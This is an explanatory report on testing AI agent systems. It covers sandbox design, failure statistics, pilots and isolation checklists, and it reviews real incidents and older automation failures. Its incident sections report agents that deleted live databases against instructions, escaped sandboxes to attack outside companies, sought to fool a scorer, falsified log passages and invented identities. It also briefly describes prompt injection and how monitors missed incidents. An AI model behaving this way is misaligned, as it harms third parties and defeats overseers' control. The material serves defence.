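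The simplified company can be very crude at this stage. Engineers might give the HR and IT agents a case in which a worker is returning, the store opens in an hour and no role has been confirmed, then see whether either asks for the missing information. They can also ask the IT agent to predict what the payroll agent will do with a job code, and compare the prediction with what happens. Reid and colleagues treat the difference as a rough measure of how well one agent anticipates another. A wrong prediction may help engineers find an instruction that rests on a false assumption about another department's agent.

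Simulations can also represent a whole business. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, developed Vending-Bench, a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. It measures whether a model can manage stock and money over a long period without help. Anthropic says that it and Andon Labs then moved the task to a real shop, where new problems arose.

### Building the sandbox

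The agents in the sandbox should be exact copies of the ones the retailer plans to release, with the same model version, instructions, memory, permissions and links. Reid and colleagues warn that small changes to one agent can greatly alter how a group behaves, so an engineer who rewords an instruction or adds a tool is effectively testing a different agent. Testers can check for this sensitivity by rewording the instructions without changing their meaning and running the same cases again. If "keep the old job code until the manager confirms the new one" and "don't change the job code before the manager confirms it" produce different records, the system is too fragile to release.

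The sandbox also needs the planned controls, such as the cap on supervisor logins, the shutdown sequence and the rule that blocks unconfirmed wages. Without them, the retailer would be testing a different system from the one it intends to run.

Substitutes replace everything the agents act on. The substitute payroll system should accept the same requests as the real one, return the same error messages and sometimes respond slowly. If it always responds at once, testers will never see what the payroll agent does when a request times out but might already have created an entry. A script could also stand in for the store managers, with some confirming a role within an hour, others taking four days and a few never replying. Engineers also have to check that no substitute passes requests to a live system.

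The data should describe invented people, so that a leak during testing harms nobody. It should also reflect the mix of people the agents will handle. If a third of the season's hires are returning staff and a tenth are former supervisors coming back to a lower job, the 300 invented hires should include 100 returning staff, 30 of them former supervisors.

Invented data can also reveal leaks between agents. If every fictional worker has a unique bank account number, testers can search for those numbers in the messages the IT agent receives, which should contain none. Telling the agents to protect privacy is not enough. Reid and colleagues cite work by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, even when explicitly instructed to protect privacy. They also cite a finding by Yang and colleagues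 that models get worse at withholding information during long interactions. The retailer should therefore test a full day's batch as well as single records.

Testers then deliberately break parts of the system, a method called fault injection. They can switch off one agent, delay its replies, corrupt a message or make two tools return contradictory results. For each fault, they check whether the system contains it, recovers from it or makes it worse. Suppose they change one worker's job code to a supervisor's, which pays $4 an hour more. Over 80 hours the payroll agent would overpay that worker by $320, and the same fault in 300 records would cost $96,000, excluding any improper refunds. Besides measuring this loss, the testers could time how long a payroll manager takes to trace the wrong payslip to the job code. Reid and colleagues propose both measurements for a manufacturer's supply chain.

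In red teaming, people look for weaknesses by acting like attackers or difficult users. One method is prompt injection, hiding an instruction in ordinary data in the hope that the model will follow it. At the retailer, a red team could add a line to a scanned identity document telling the HR agent to mark the role as confirmed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real weakness of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where a specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without any action by the user. The flaw has since been patched. Red teams should work independently of the developers or earn rewards for finding real faults, because the developers have a deadline to meet.

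A test can end with the right wage even though an agent broke a rule on the way, for example by opening bank details it didn't need. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the process as well as the outcome, including how often agents violate constraints, how complete the logs are and how often attacks succeed. The agents' own explanations are weaker evidence, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its action.

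The sandbox run would cover 6,000 actions for 300 hires, more than testers can read closely. A separate language model can sort the messages and mark likely misunderstandings, but it may miss the same errors the agents miss. Testers should first compare its labels with people's judgements on a sample, and repeat the comparison whenever the agents or the judging model change.

### What 300 clean runs can prove

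A company can't work out how reliable a system is from its agents' separate scores. Suppose each of the retailer's three agents handles its share of the work correctly for 98% of hires. If their errors are independent, all three will be right for 0.98³, or about 94.1%, of hires, and about 176 of the 3,000 hires will have at least one error. The system's reliability would be 98% if the errors always fell on the same hires, and 94% if they never overlapped.

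These figures hold only if an agent performs as well on another agent's output as it did on the testers' clean examples. With the old job codes, every agent would score 100% when tested alone, but the system would get 300 of 3,000 hires wrong, so its accuracy would be only 90%.

The retailer therefore has to test the agents together. Suppose 300 invented hires pass through the sandbox without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So testers can rule out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1%, about 30 of the 3,000 real hires would have a wrong result.

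This limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs. Reducing it to 0.1%, or three hires, takes about 3,000 clean runs, the same as the retailer's number of real hires. One failure in the original 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%, or 47 hires.

The calculation works only if the invented hires are independent and typical of the real ones. Running the same person through the system 300 times shows how much the agents vary between attempts, but little about how they would handle other hires. Testers should count deliberately difficult cases separately, because including them would distort the failure rate. For rare faults, Reid and colleagues consider adversarial tests more useful than many more ordinary runs.

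The 1% limit also applies only to the sandbox. To estimate the failure rate in real use, Reid and colleagues multiply the simulated failure rate, p, by a safety factor, n. For example, if two of 300 simulated hires fail and the retailer sets n at 3, the estimate is 0.67% × 3 = 2%, or 60 of the 3,000 hires. The factor should be small for a well-tested simulation of a simple setting and larger for a complex setting.

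If no simulated hire fails, p is zero, so the estimate is zero however large the safety factor is. The retailer could instead apply the factor to the 1% limit. With n at 3, this gives 3%, or 90 hires. This extends the published method, which starts from an observed rate. The result is a cautious planning figure rather than a forecast, and it would help the retailer decide how many payroll clerks to keep free for corrections.

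### What a pilot adds

Project Vend shows how much real customers can add to a test. In early 2025 an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in a San Francisco office. The shop, a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment, sold real goods to Anthropic staff. The agent chose the stock, set prices, searched the web and talked to customers on Slack. Some parts of the test were simulated. The agent's email tool could not send real messages, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

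The shop lost money. Staff started asking for tungsten cubes, a request that a scripted customer in a sandbox would probably never have made. The agent quoted prices for them without research and sold metal cubes at a loss. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. When an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

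Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and two more agents. One designed merchandise, and the other acted as chief executive, setting targets for the shopkeeping agent and deciding on its financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80% and the agents gave away half as many items. But the chief executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. These cost the shop the entire sale rather than part of it, so tracking only discounts would have greatly overstated the improvement.

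The chief executive and the shopkeeper ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses. When an employee proposed fixing the price of January's onions in advance, both agents were ready to sign the contract. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The merchandise agent worked better, which Anthropic attributes partly to the agent's clearly separate role.

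Weeks with losses had largely disappeared by the end of the second phase. Anthropic largely credits a procedure that made the shopkeeping agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But the evidence that any single change caused the improvement is weak, because the models, tools and instructions changed during the project and there was no comparison shop. Staff had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which made the agents' task easier. The company then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try to trick the agents, and the reporters found several ways to get free goods. Current models may avoid many of these mistakes, so the project is better evidence about how to run a pilot than about what agents can do in late 2026.

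The retailer's pilot could cover 100 hires in a few stores. It would have to start at least a month before the main season, so that it includes a payday. A payroll manager would check every wage before releasing it, and store managers would check every login.

This supervision protects the workers, but Reid and colleagues warn that close human involvement in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people step back. The retailer should therefore count every correction as a failure of the agents, even if no worker noticed anything wrong.

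A pilot of this size gives a less precise failure rate than the sandbox. If nothing goes wrong in 100 hires, testers can rule out only rates above about 3%. But the pilot can show whether the sandbox left something out. Suppose two of the 100 workers had changed their surnames since last winter and the HR agent gave each of them a second record. If the sandbox never produced this fault, the retailer should add name changes to it and rerun the tests, even though there were only two errors. Comparing the two failure rates would also give the retailer some evidence for its safety factor, which until then is a guess.

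### Monitored release

At the last stage, most results take effect without a person checking them first. The retailer can limit the damage from any mistakes by starting with one day's work, about 150 hires. The accountable owner compares the new hires' job codes and logins with the store managers' lists before allowing the agents to continue.

Monitoring has to cover known faults and allow for unknown ones. IT can count supervisor logins automatically, but a new hire may be the first to notice a fault nobody planned for. She needs somebody to call, and that person needs a way to reach the owner. The owner should compare each week's error rate with the pilot's, since performance can get worse over time. The retailer should also keep the sandbox running all season to test updates, and ask its suppliers to postpone optional ones.

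Reid and colleagues found that many agents remain experiments because risk assessors refuse to approve behaviour they can't describe in advance. Companies usually respond by narrowing what the agent may do. This suits the retailer, whose agents have only 20 actions per hire, but it would remove much of the value of a general office assistant. A company might instead extend such an assistant's duties gradually as evidence builds up, as it would with an apprentice.

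### Why a passing system can still fail

External validity is how well a test result holds in real use. Tests usually have fewer tools, shorter runs and tidier data than the real job, and each simplification can hide a fault. An HR agent that chooses correctly between five tools may choose badly between fifty. Making the sandbox more elaborate only partly solves this. According to Reid and colleagues, a complex simulation can look realistic in general and still be hard to match to one workplace. For example, the retailer may simulate a convincing store manager who is little like its own.

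The real system may also contain agents that nobody tested. A new hire could use her own AI assistant to fill in the retailer's forms, or a store manager's email assistant could answer the request to confirm a role. If the email assistant answered, a control that depends on the manager's knowledge would become another handoff between agents. Reid and colleagues warn that outside agents can enter a system this way and cause failures that the company's own controls were not designed for.

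More testing can't remove all of this uncertainty. The number of possible situations grows very quickly as a company adds agents. Agents also adapt to each other and to their shared files, so a system may behave differently in its third week than in its first.

Tests can also exaggerate the danger. The office shop's customers spent months trying to trick the agent, which most shoppers would not do. A retailer that judged its agents only by red-team results might reject a system that makes fewer mistakes than its clerks. It should find out how often people made the same errors last winter. If clerks got 2% of wages wrong, a 1% error rate from the agents may be an improvement, provided their mistakes are no larger or harder to correct.

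### What each department should add to the tests

Each department should supply cases from its own work and write down the correct result for each before the test begins. If testers decide what is correct afterwards, they may accept whatever the agents produced.

| Department | Cases to add | What the testers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | A worker asks the HR agent what she will earn; a hire is under 18; a contract promises a higher rate than the job code gives | Promises that contradict the contract; shifts or duties the law forbids; underpayment |
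| Compliance | An auditor picks ten finished hires and asks why each has that login and wage | Whether the logs alone let the auditor trace each result to its source |
| HR | A surname has changed since last winter; two hires share a name; someone withdraws before the first day; a manager never confirms a role | Duplicate or mixed-up records; logins for people who never started; wages based on old roles |
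| IT and security | A reply arrives late; a message arrives twice; a supplier updates a model halfway through a batch; somebody orders a shutdown | Repeated entries; different treatment of similar hires; agents that keep working after the order |

The departments should then combine their cases, because a fault between agents often involves two ordinary events that different people know about. HR knows that surnames change, and IT knows that a delayed reply can make an agent send the same request again. Together, these events could give one worker two records and two wages, even if the system handles each one correctly alone. If each of the four departments brings five cases and the testers pair every case with each one from the other departments, they get 150 combinations, half the number of hires in the main sandbox run.

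## When a test environment is not sealed off

All of these tests rely on a sandbox with no route to live systems. In 2025 and 2026, several organisations discovered that their sandboxes were connected to live systems, usually after an agent had deleted live data or broken into someone else's computers.

### What isolation consists of

Isolation has five parts, and a gap in any one can make the others ineffective. Companies divide the work differently, so the last column shows only a common arrangement.

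| Part | What isolation requires | Who usually answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Test machines can't reach live systems or the internet, either directly or through another machine | IT's infrastructure team |
| Credentials | No password, key or access token in the test works on a live system | The security team, with the developers who create the keys |
| Data | The agent works on invented records or copies, and can't change the originals | The department that owns the records, with the database team |
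| Backups | Copies of live data sit under a separate account that the agent can't use | IT operations |
| Outside services | Substitutes replace email, payments and hosting, or strict limits apply to them | The person who manages each supplier, with IT |

At the retailer, IT might block internet access and HR might supply made-up employee records. But if an engineer leaves a working password for the live payroll system in a settings file, the payroll agent could still pay out real money. The agents' accountable owner therefore has to answer for the whole test environment.

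A contractor that runs a test controls most of these settings, while its client decides what the agent should be able to reach. Unless they agree on this in writing, each may assume the other has checked the settings.

### Two companies that lost live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. A little over a week into the project, he told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. Around 18 July it deleted his live database anyway. By his account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried Replit's restore function and it worked.

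The agent had been developing the application on the live version's database, and only a written instruction protected the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said such a deletion should never be possible. Within days the company began giving customers separate development and live databases automatically. It also announced a mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them.

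PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had a separate test environment. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) had run into a credentials problem there and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database. The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane said he had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions across the account.

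The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The most recent other copy Crane could find was three months old, so his staff began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data from its own copies. It also changed the command so that deletions take effect only after a delay.

Most of these details come from the two customers, although both vendors acknowledged the deletions. Responsibility at PocketOS was divided between Crane's company, which left a token where an agent could find it, and Railway, which decided how much the token could do and where to store the backups. Fixing either side's mistake would probably have saved the live database or at least a recent copy.

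### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which its customers use, and the other was a research model it did not plan to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent tries to turn a known software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, so it depended heavily on the sandbox to contain them.

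In a technical report published that August, OpenAI says that the agents ran in isolated containers with no direct internet access. They could install software only through an internal package library, which OpenAI hosted. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents apart from each other, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI was responsible for all of this isolation because it built the environment and was testing its own models.

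But all the agents shared the package library, which gave them a way around both barriers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

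Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved in OpenAI's own tests. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers online, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, the agents kept looking outside the sandbox for a way to succeed at tasks they couldn't solve.

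OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | Leaders of incident response still did not know how significant the messages were in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
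| 5 July | The package library had failed, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter limits and reported a flaw to its developer |
| 7 July | No further warning that the report describes | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests, and agents were back on the internet the next day |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
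| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |

The last alert came from activity against OpenAI itself, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation, which helped the companies realise they were looking at the same incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

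OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, but shutting down the models took longer. Staff reported that the research model's whole family had been shut down by 23 July. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main research model, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

OpenAI has since restricted outgoing connections and added a second, independent layer of network controls. Automated monitors now examine agents' reasoning and actions, and a severe alert pages staff at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company is also specifying which teams must join a response and who may stop a test. It estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate already knowing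 what to look for.

METR's investigation independently supports the account of what the agents did, but not of how OpenAI responded. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying events from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the company's investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says it noted the redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The evidence that warnings were missed therefore comes from OpenAI's own report. The company had little reason to invent this, so it is more credible than the company's forecasts about the new controls.

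Ordinary companies usually run agents with more safeguards than OpenAI used here. In OpenAI's early experiments, the instructions and software from one of its products made the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But Replit's and PocketOS's agents were commercial products doing ordinary work, and their users still lost live data because the agents' work was not kept separate from it.

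### Tests run by a contractor

After OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found in tests built by Irregular, a security-testing company. Each test gave a Claude model a fictional scenario and a secret to steal from another machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and a wrong setting that neither company knew about.

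The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic halted all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it examined. In the most serious one, a model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Another model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

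Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings three days later. The earliest incident happened in April, so the incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed them either.

Anthropic's first search covered the runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, so a mistake about which tests were connected could cause it to miss incidents. In August, while assembling records for METR, the company discovered more runs that had been connected. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, one of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million records, including many from other kinds of tests and from training, and found no other case as serious.

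Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models seemed to believe everything they encountered was simulated. The later assessment says Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It found that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they acted recklessly to complete their tasks. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The wrong setting gave the models access to real systems, and their behaviour affected how much harm followed.

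Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes how one real company became a target. It says that Irregular's engineers chose a company name they believed to be fictional, but the name matched a little-known web domain that their initial review had missed. The instructions gave the right addresses inside the simulation, and most runs stayed there, but in a few the model went to the real domain. On 3 November, chief executive Dan Lahav said of the network error that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

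Other clients had the same problem. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, reports that Irregular also ran the environments in a case that Meta disclosed and in a separate OpenAI test. According to EDRM (2026), Meta confirmed that its evaluator had misconfigured a test of a Muse Spark model. In the OpenAI test, the model was again told that it had no internet access when it did, and it attacked a real site whose name matched the fictional target's (SC Media, *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) lists Google among the companies that have reported agents going rogue, but that alone doesn't show that Google's case had the same cause.

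Irregular says that its customers' disclosures all refer to one underlying issue in a single test scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. A critic named Woodward told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

The disagreement affects what Irregular's clients need to do. Withdrawing one scenario would be enough if the fault was confined to it, but if Irregular's general method of controlling internet access was at fault, clients need to check every test it ran for them. Anthropic's three scenarios and Lahav's remark about unconfigured controls fit a general fault better, but neither company has published enough about the settings to prove it.

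Irregular plans to document each test's setup with the client and to recheck names before every run. It has also formed an internal team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

Anthropic also commissioned METR to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had received broadly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. This gives METR more freedom than it had at OpenAI in August. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*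 points out that METR's 5 November report on AI research at Anthropic is separate from this investigation.

### A test with the internet deliberately left on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. AISI had also switched off the filters that the models' developers normally use to block cyber attacks. No agent escaped, because the permitted environment included the internet. The risk was that an agent would use this access for something outside its task.

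*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. ComplexDiscovery counts 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence people who maintain open-source software. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

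Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500. The gap between this rate and AISI's is a poor measure of how careful each organisation was. AISI had given all its agents a route to real people and services, while many of the runs Anthropic searched may never have had a working connection. Anthropic was also looking for break-ins, while AISI counted any unauthorised action.

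AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests while they run, and reassessed how it designs them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says that AISI could then resume most of its testing but still had more security work to do.

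### Who should have checked, and why it took so long

The public accounts show that Anthropic and Irregular understood the same tests differently and that neither checked the internet connection. It is unclear from these accounts whose job it was to check. Irregular sometimes provides controlled internet access to make a test realistic, so a client could easily assume that a test was closed when Irregular thought it was open. This could explain the misunderstanding, but neither company has confirmed it.

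Time pressure may also have contributed. Irregular says it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. But it doesn't blame the deadline for the error, and its account doesn't show that more time would have led anyone to test the connection.

A quick attempt to open a public website from one of Irregular's test machines should have revealed the mistake, regardless of the model's instructions. The same check would not have been enough for OpenAI's environment, where the direct route to the internet was closed but the agents found an indirect one. OpenAI needed people to look for weaknesses in the services its agents were allowed to use.

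Reading a sample of records was unlikely to expose the problem. Someone at Anthropic who read 100 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 0.4% chance of finding any of the six bad ones. For an even chance, they would have had to read more than 15,000 runs, and Anthropic says that each run in its incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Irregular adds that the records of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary security tools flag much of what the model is supposed to do.

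Watching the network is easier. In an environment that should be closed, any successful connection to the outside is a fault, so nobody has to judge what the model intended. Watching the network also avoids a weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning. When Anthropic tried its new monitors of this kind on the old incidents, they missed the harmful software package because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

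OpenAI had a different problem, because its tools raised alarms and its staff investigated them. The report shows that an internal team saw the agents' messages in May, and that in July the leaders of incident response didn't grasp their importance. It doesn't explain why the information didn't reach them, or why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI's decision to define who may stop a test suggests that this authority was unclear, but a company might make the same change after any serious incident.

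### Checks before and during a test

Clear instructions can reduce the risk. The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did not say which systems were off limits. In November 2026 Anthropic published results from Siren, a test that puts agents in deliberately weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful outside. ETV Bharat reports that recent Claude models looked or reached outside in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios. The rate fell to about 2% or less when the instructions described the sandbox and its rules. Anthropic was testing its own models, and only in simulations. Even at 2%, a company running thousands of tests would see many attempts, so it still needs the barriers.

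SC Media's commentary recommends that clients be able to find out, months later, whether their tests used a faulty setup. To make this possible, the contractor must record which configuration each run used and who approved it, and the contract can require these records.

| When | Check | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | List every route out, including shared internal services, and name a person who answers for each | OpenAI's agents used a package library that they all shared |
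| Before | From inside the test, try to reach a public website and a live system; client and contractor both keep the result | Anthropic and Irregular had not verified that the internet was off |
| Before | Search the agent's files for passwords and tokens, and confirm that none works on a live system | PocketOS's agent found a token in an unrelated file |
| Before | Confirm that the agent's account cannot change the live database | Replit's agent ignored a written instruction to make no changes |
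| Before | Keep backups under a separate account and practise restoring one | Railway stored PocketOS's backups in the volume that the agent deleted |
| Before each run | Check invented names and web addresses against real ones | Irregular's fictional company shared its name with a real domain |
| Before | Remove tasks that nobody can solve, or limit how long agents may try | Most tasks in the OpenAI agents' messages were ones no model had solved |
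| Before | Tell the agent which systems it may use and what to do if it can't finish | Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look |
| During | In a closed test, stop the run at any outside connection | Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months |
| During | In a test with internet access, limit the destinations and watch the agent's actions live | AISI's agents acted against real people in a small number of runs |
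| During | Store logs where agents can't alter them | METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated |
| During | Give the person on call the power to stop every run, and pause if an alert remains unexplained after 30 minutes | OpenAI's on-call staff let ExploitGym continue on 27 June |
| After any repair | Repeat the checks before restarting | OpenAI resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet on 8 July |
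| Throughout | Record the configuration of each run | Anthropic's first search missed some runs that had internet access |

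## What investigations of earlier automated systems found about culture

Most public accounts of the sandbox failures of 2025 and 2026 came from the companies involved, often within weeks. Three older cases offer better evidence about safety culture, because investigators spent months on them and had internal documents and testimony. In the first, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. In the second, a robotaxi company failed to tell regulators the worst part of an accident. In the third, an Australian government scheme demanded money from people who didn't owe it. In each case an organisation used an automated system on the public, and its staff had to notice problems and report them, though none of the systems was an AI agent built on a language model.

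### How investigators study culture

Investigators infer an organisation's priorities from what people did, because they can't observe those priorities directly. They interview staff at several levels and compare the answers with messages and records from the time. They look at staffing, including whether anyone was responsible for managing safety and had the experience to do it. They check whether managers enforced the organisation's own rules. They trace individual warnings to see who received them and what changed as a result.

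The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, assessed safety culture after the test-car crash. For *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its investigators looked for safety policies, a process for managing risks, regular checks that the protections worked, and training and communication that reached the staff. These are easier to verify than attitudes, but a company could have all of them on paper and still ignore them.

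How far to trust a finding about culture depends partly on who made it:

| Kind of evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official inquiry | Independent of the organisation, often with legal powers to obtain records | Starts from a known disaster |
| Review that the company commissioned | Wide access to staff and internal messages | The company pays for it and sets its scope |
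| Company's own account | Knowledge that outsiders lack | The company chooses what to leave out |
| Press report | Can reach staff who won't speak officially | Readers often can't check the sources |

The grade also depends on the type of claim. A company's admission that it broke its own rules is more credible than its claim to have fixed the problem. An official inquiry may establish exactly what happened but give a less certain explanation of why.

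### Uber: a driver whom nobody was checking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo that Uber had modified to drive itself hit and killed her. Uber was testing the car with one employee in the driver's seat, a vehicle operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it never predicted that she would cross in front of the car. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

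The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. The engineers had programmed a one-second wait at this point to avoid braking hard for false alarms. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and it was designed not to use emergency braking if that would only make a crash less severe. The design relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

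The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, enough to prevent the crash. It therefore named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The investigators also asked why Uber had not noticed that its operators might stop watching.

Uber could detect operators using their phones, which its rules forbade, because each car had a camera facing the operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used the videos to identify 18 operators who had broken the rule, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually did so only after somebody reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked this operator's videos. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her a performance reward a few months earlier.

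Her behaviour on the night of the crash would have been easy to spot. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022), which collects the published findings, reports that she looked away from the road for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Nobody knows whether she did the same on earlier trips. If she did, a supervisor could probably have found out by watching a few minutes of video.

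Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver to record unusual events. Uber then gave the cars a tablet that made recording easier, and combined the two jobs so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague in the next seat to notice if they were watching a television show. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' self-driving subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

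Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or full-time safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also handled the safety manager's duties. The same person was therefore responsible for both running the tests and judging whether they were too dangerous.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, a decline in attention closely related to automation bias. It called these failings "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". On this account, managers habitually wrote rules without checking that anyone followed them. That habit made it seem acceptable to leave one operator alone in each car, including the operator who wasn't watching on 18 March.

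Some simpler explanations are partly right, and one of them is technical. Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's self-driving system was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, and its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which command took priority. Both systems were running together by December 2018. The obstacle was real, but Uber removed it within nine months once it had a strong reason to.

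Weak regulation also contributed. Arizona allowed tests like these without examining companies' safety plans, so no outsider forced Uber to write one. This doesn't explain why Uber failed to enforce its own phone rule. Herzberg also contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk after taking enough methamphetamine to impair her judgement. But operators told investigators that they regularly met people crossing in such places, and Uber trained them for it.

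Inexperience is harder to rule out. Uber had set up the division only in 2015, and a young organisation may lack procedures because nobody has thought of them yet, whatever its values. The best evidence against this explanation is that Uber didn't apply its written drug-testing policy to this operator. The policy required tests before hiring, at random and after a crash, but she had never taken one, and nobody asked her to after Herzberg's death, although her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB found that drugs played no part in her driving, so this lapse didn't cause the crash, but it shows that managers neglected a procedure they already had, in a matter unrelated to the phone rule.

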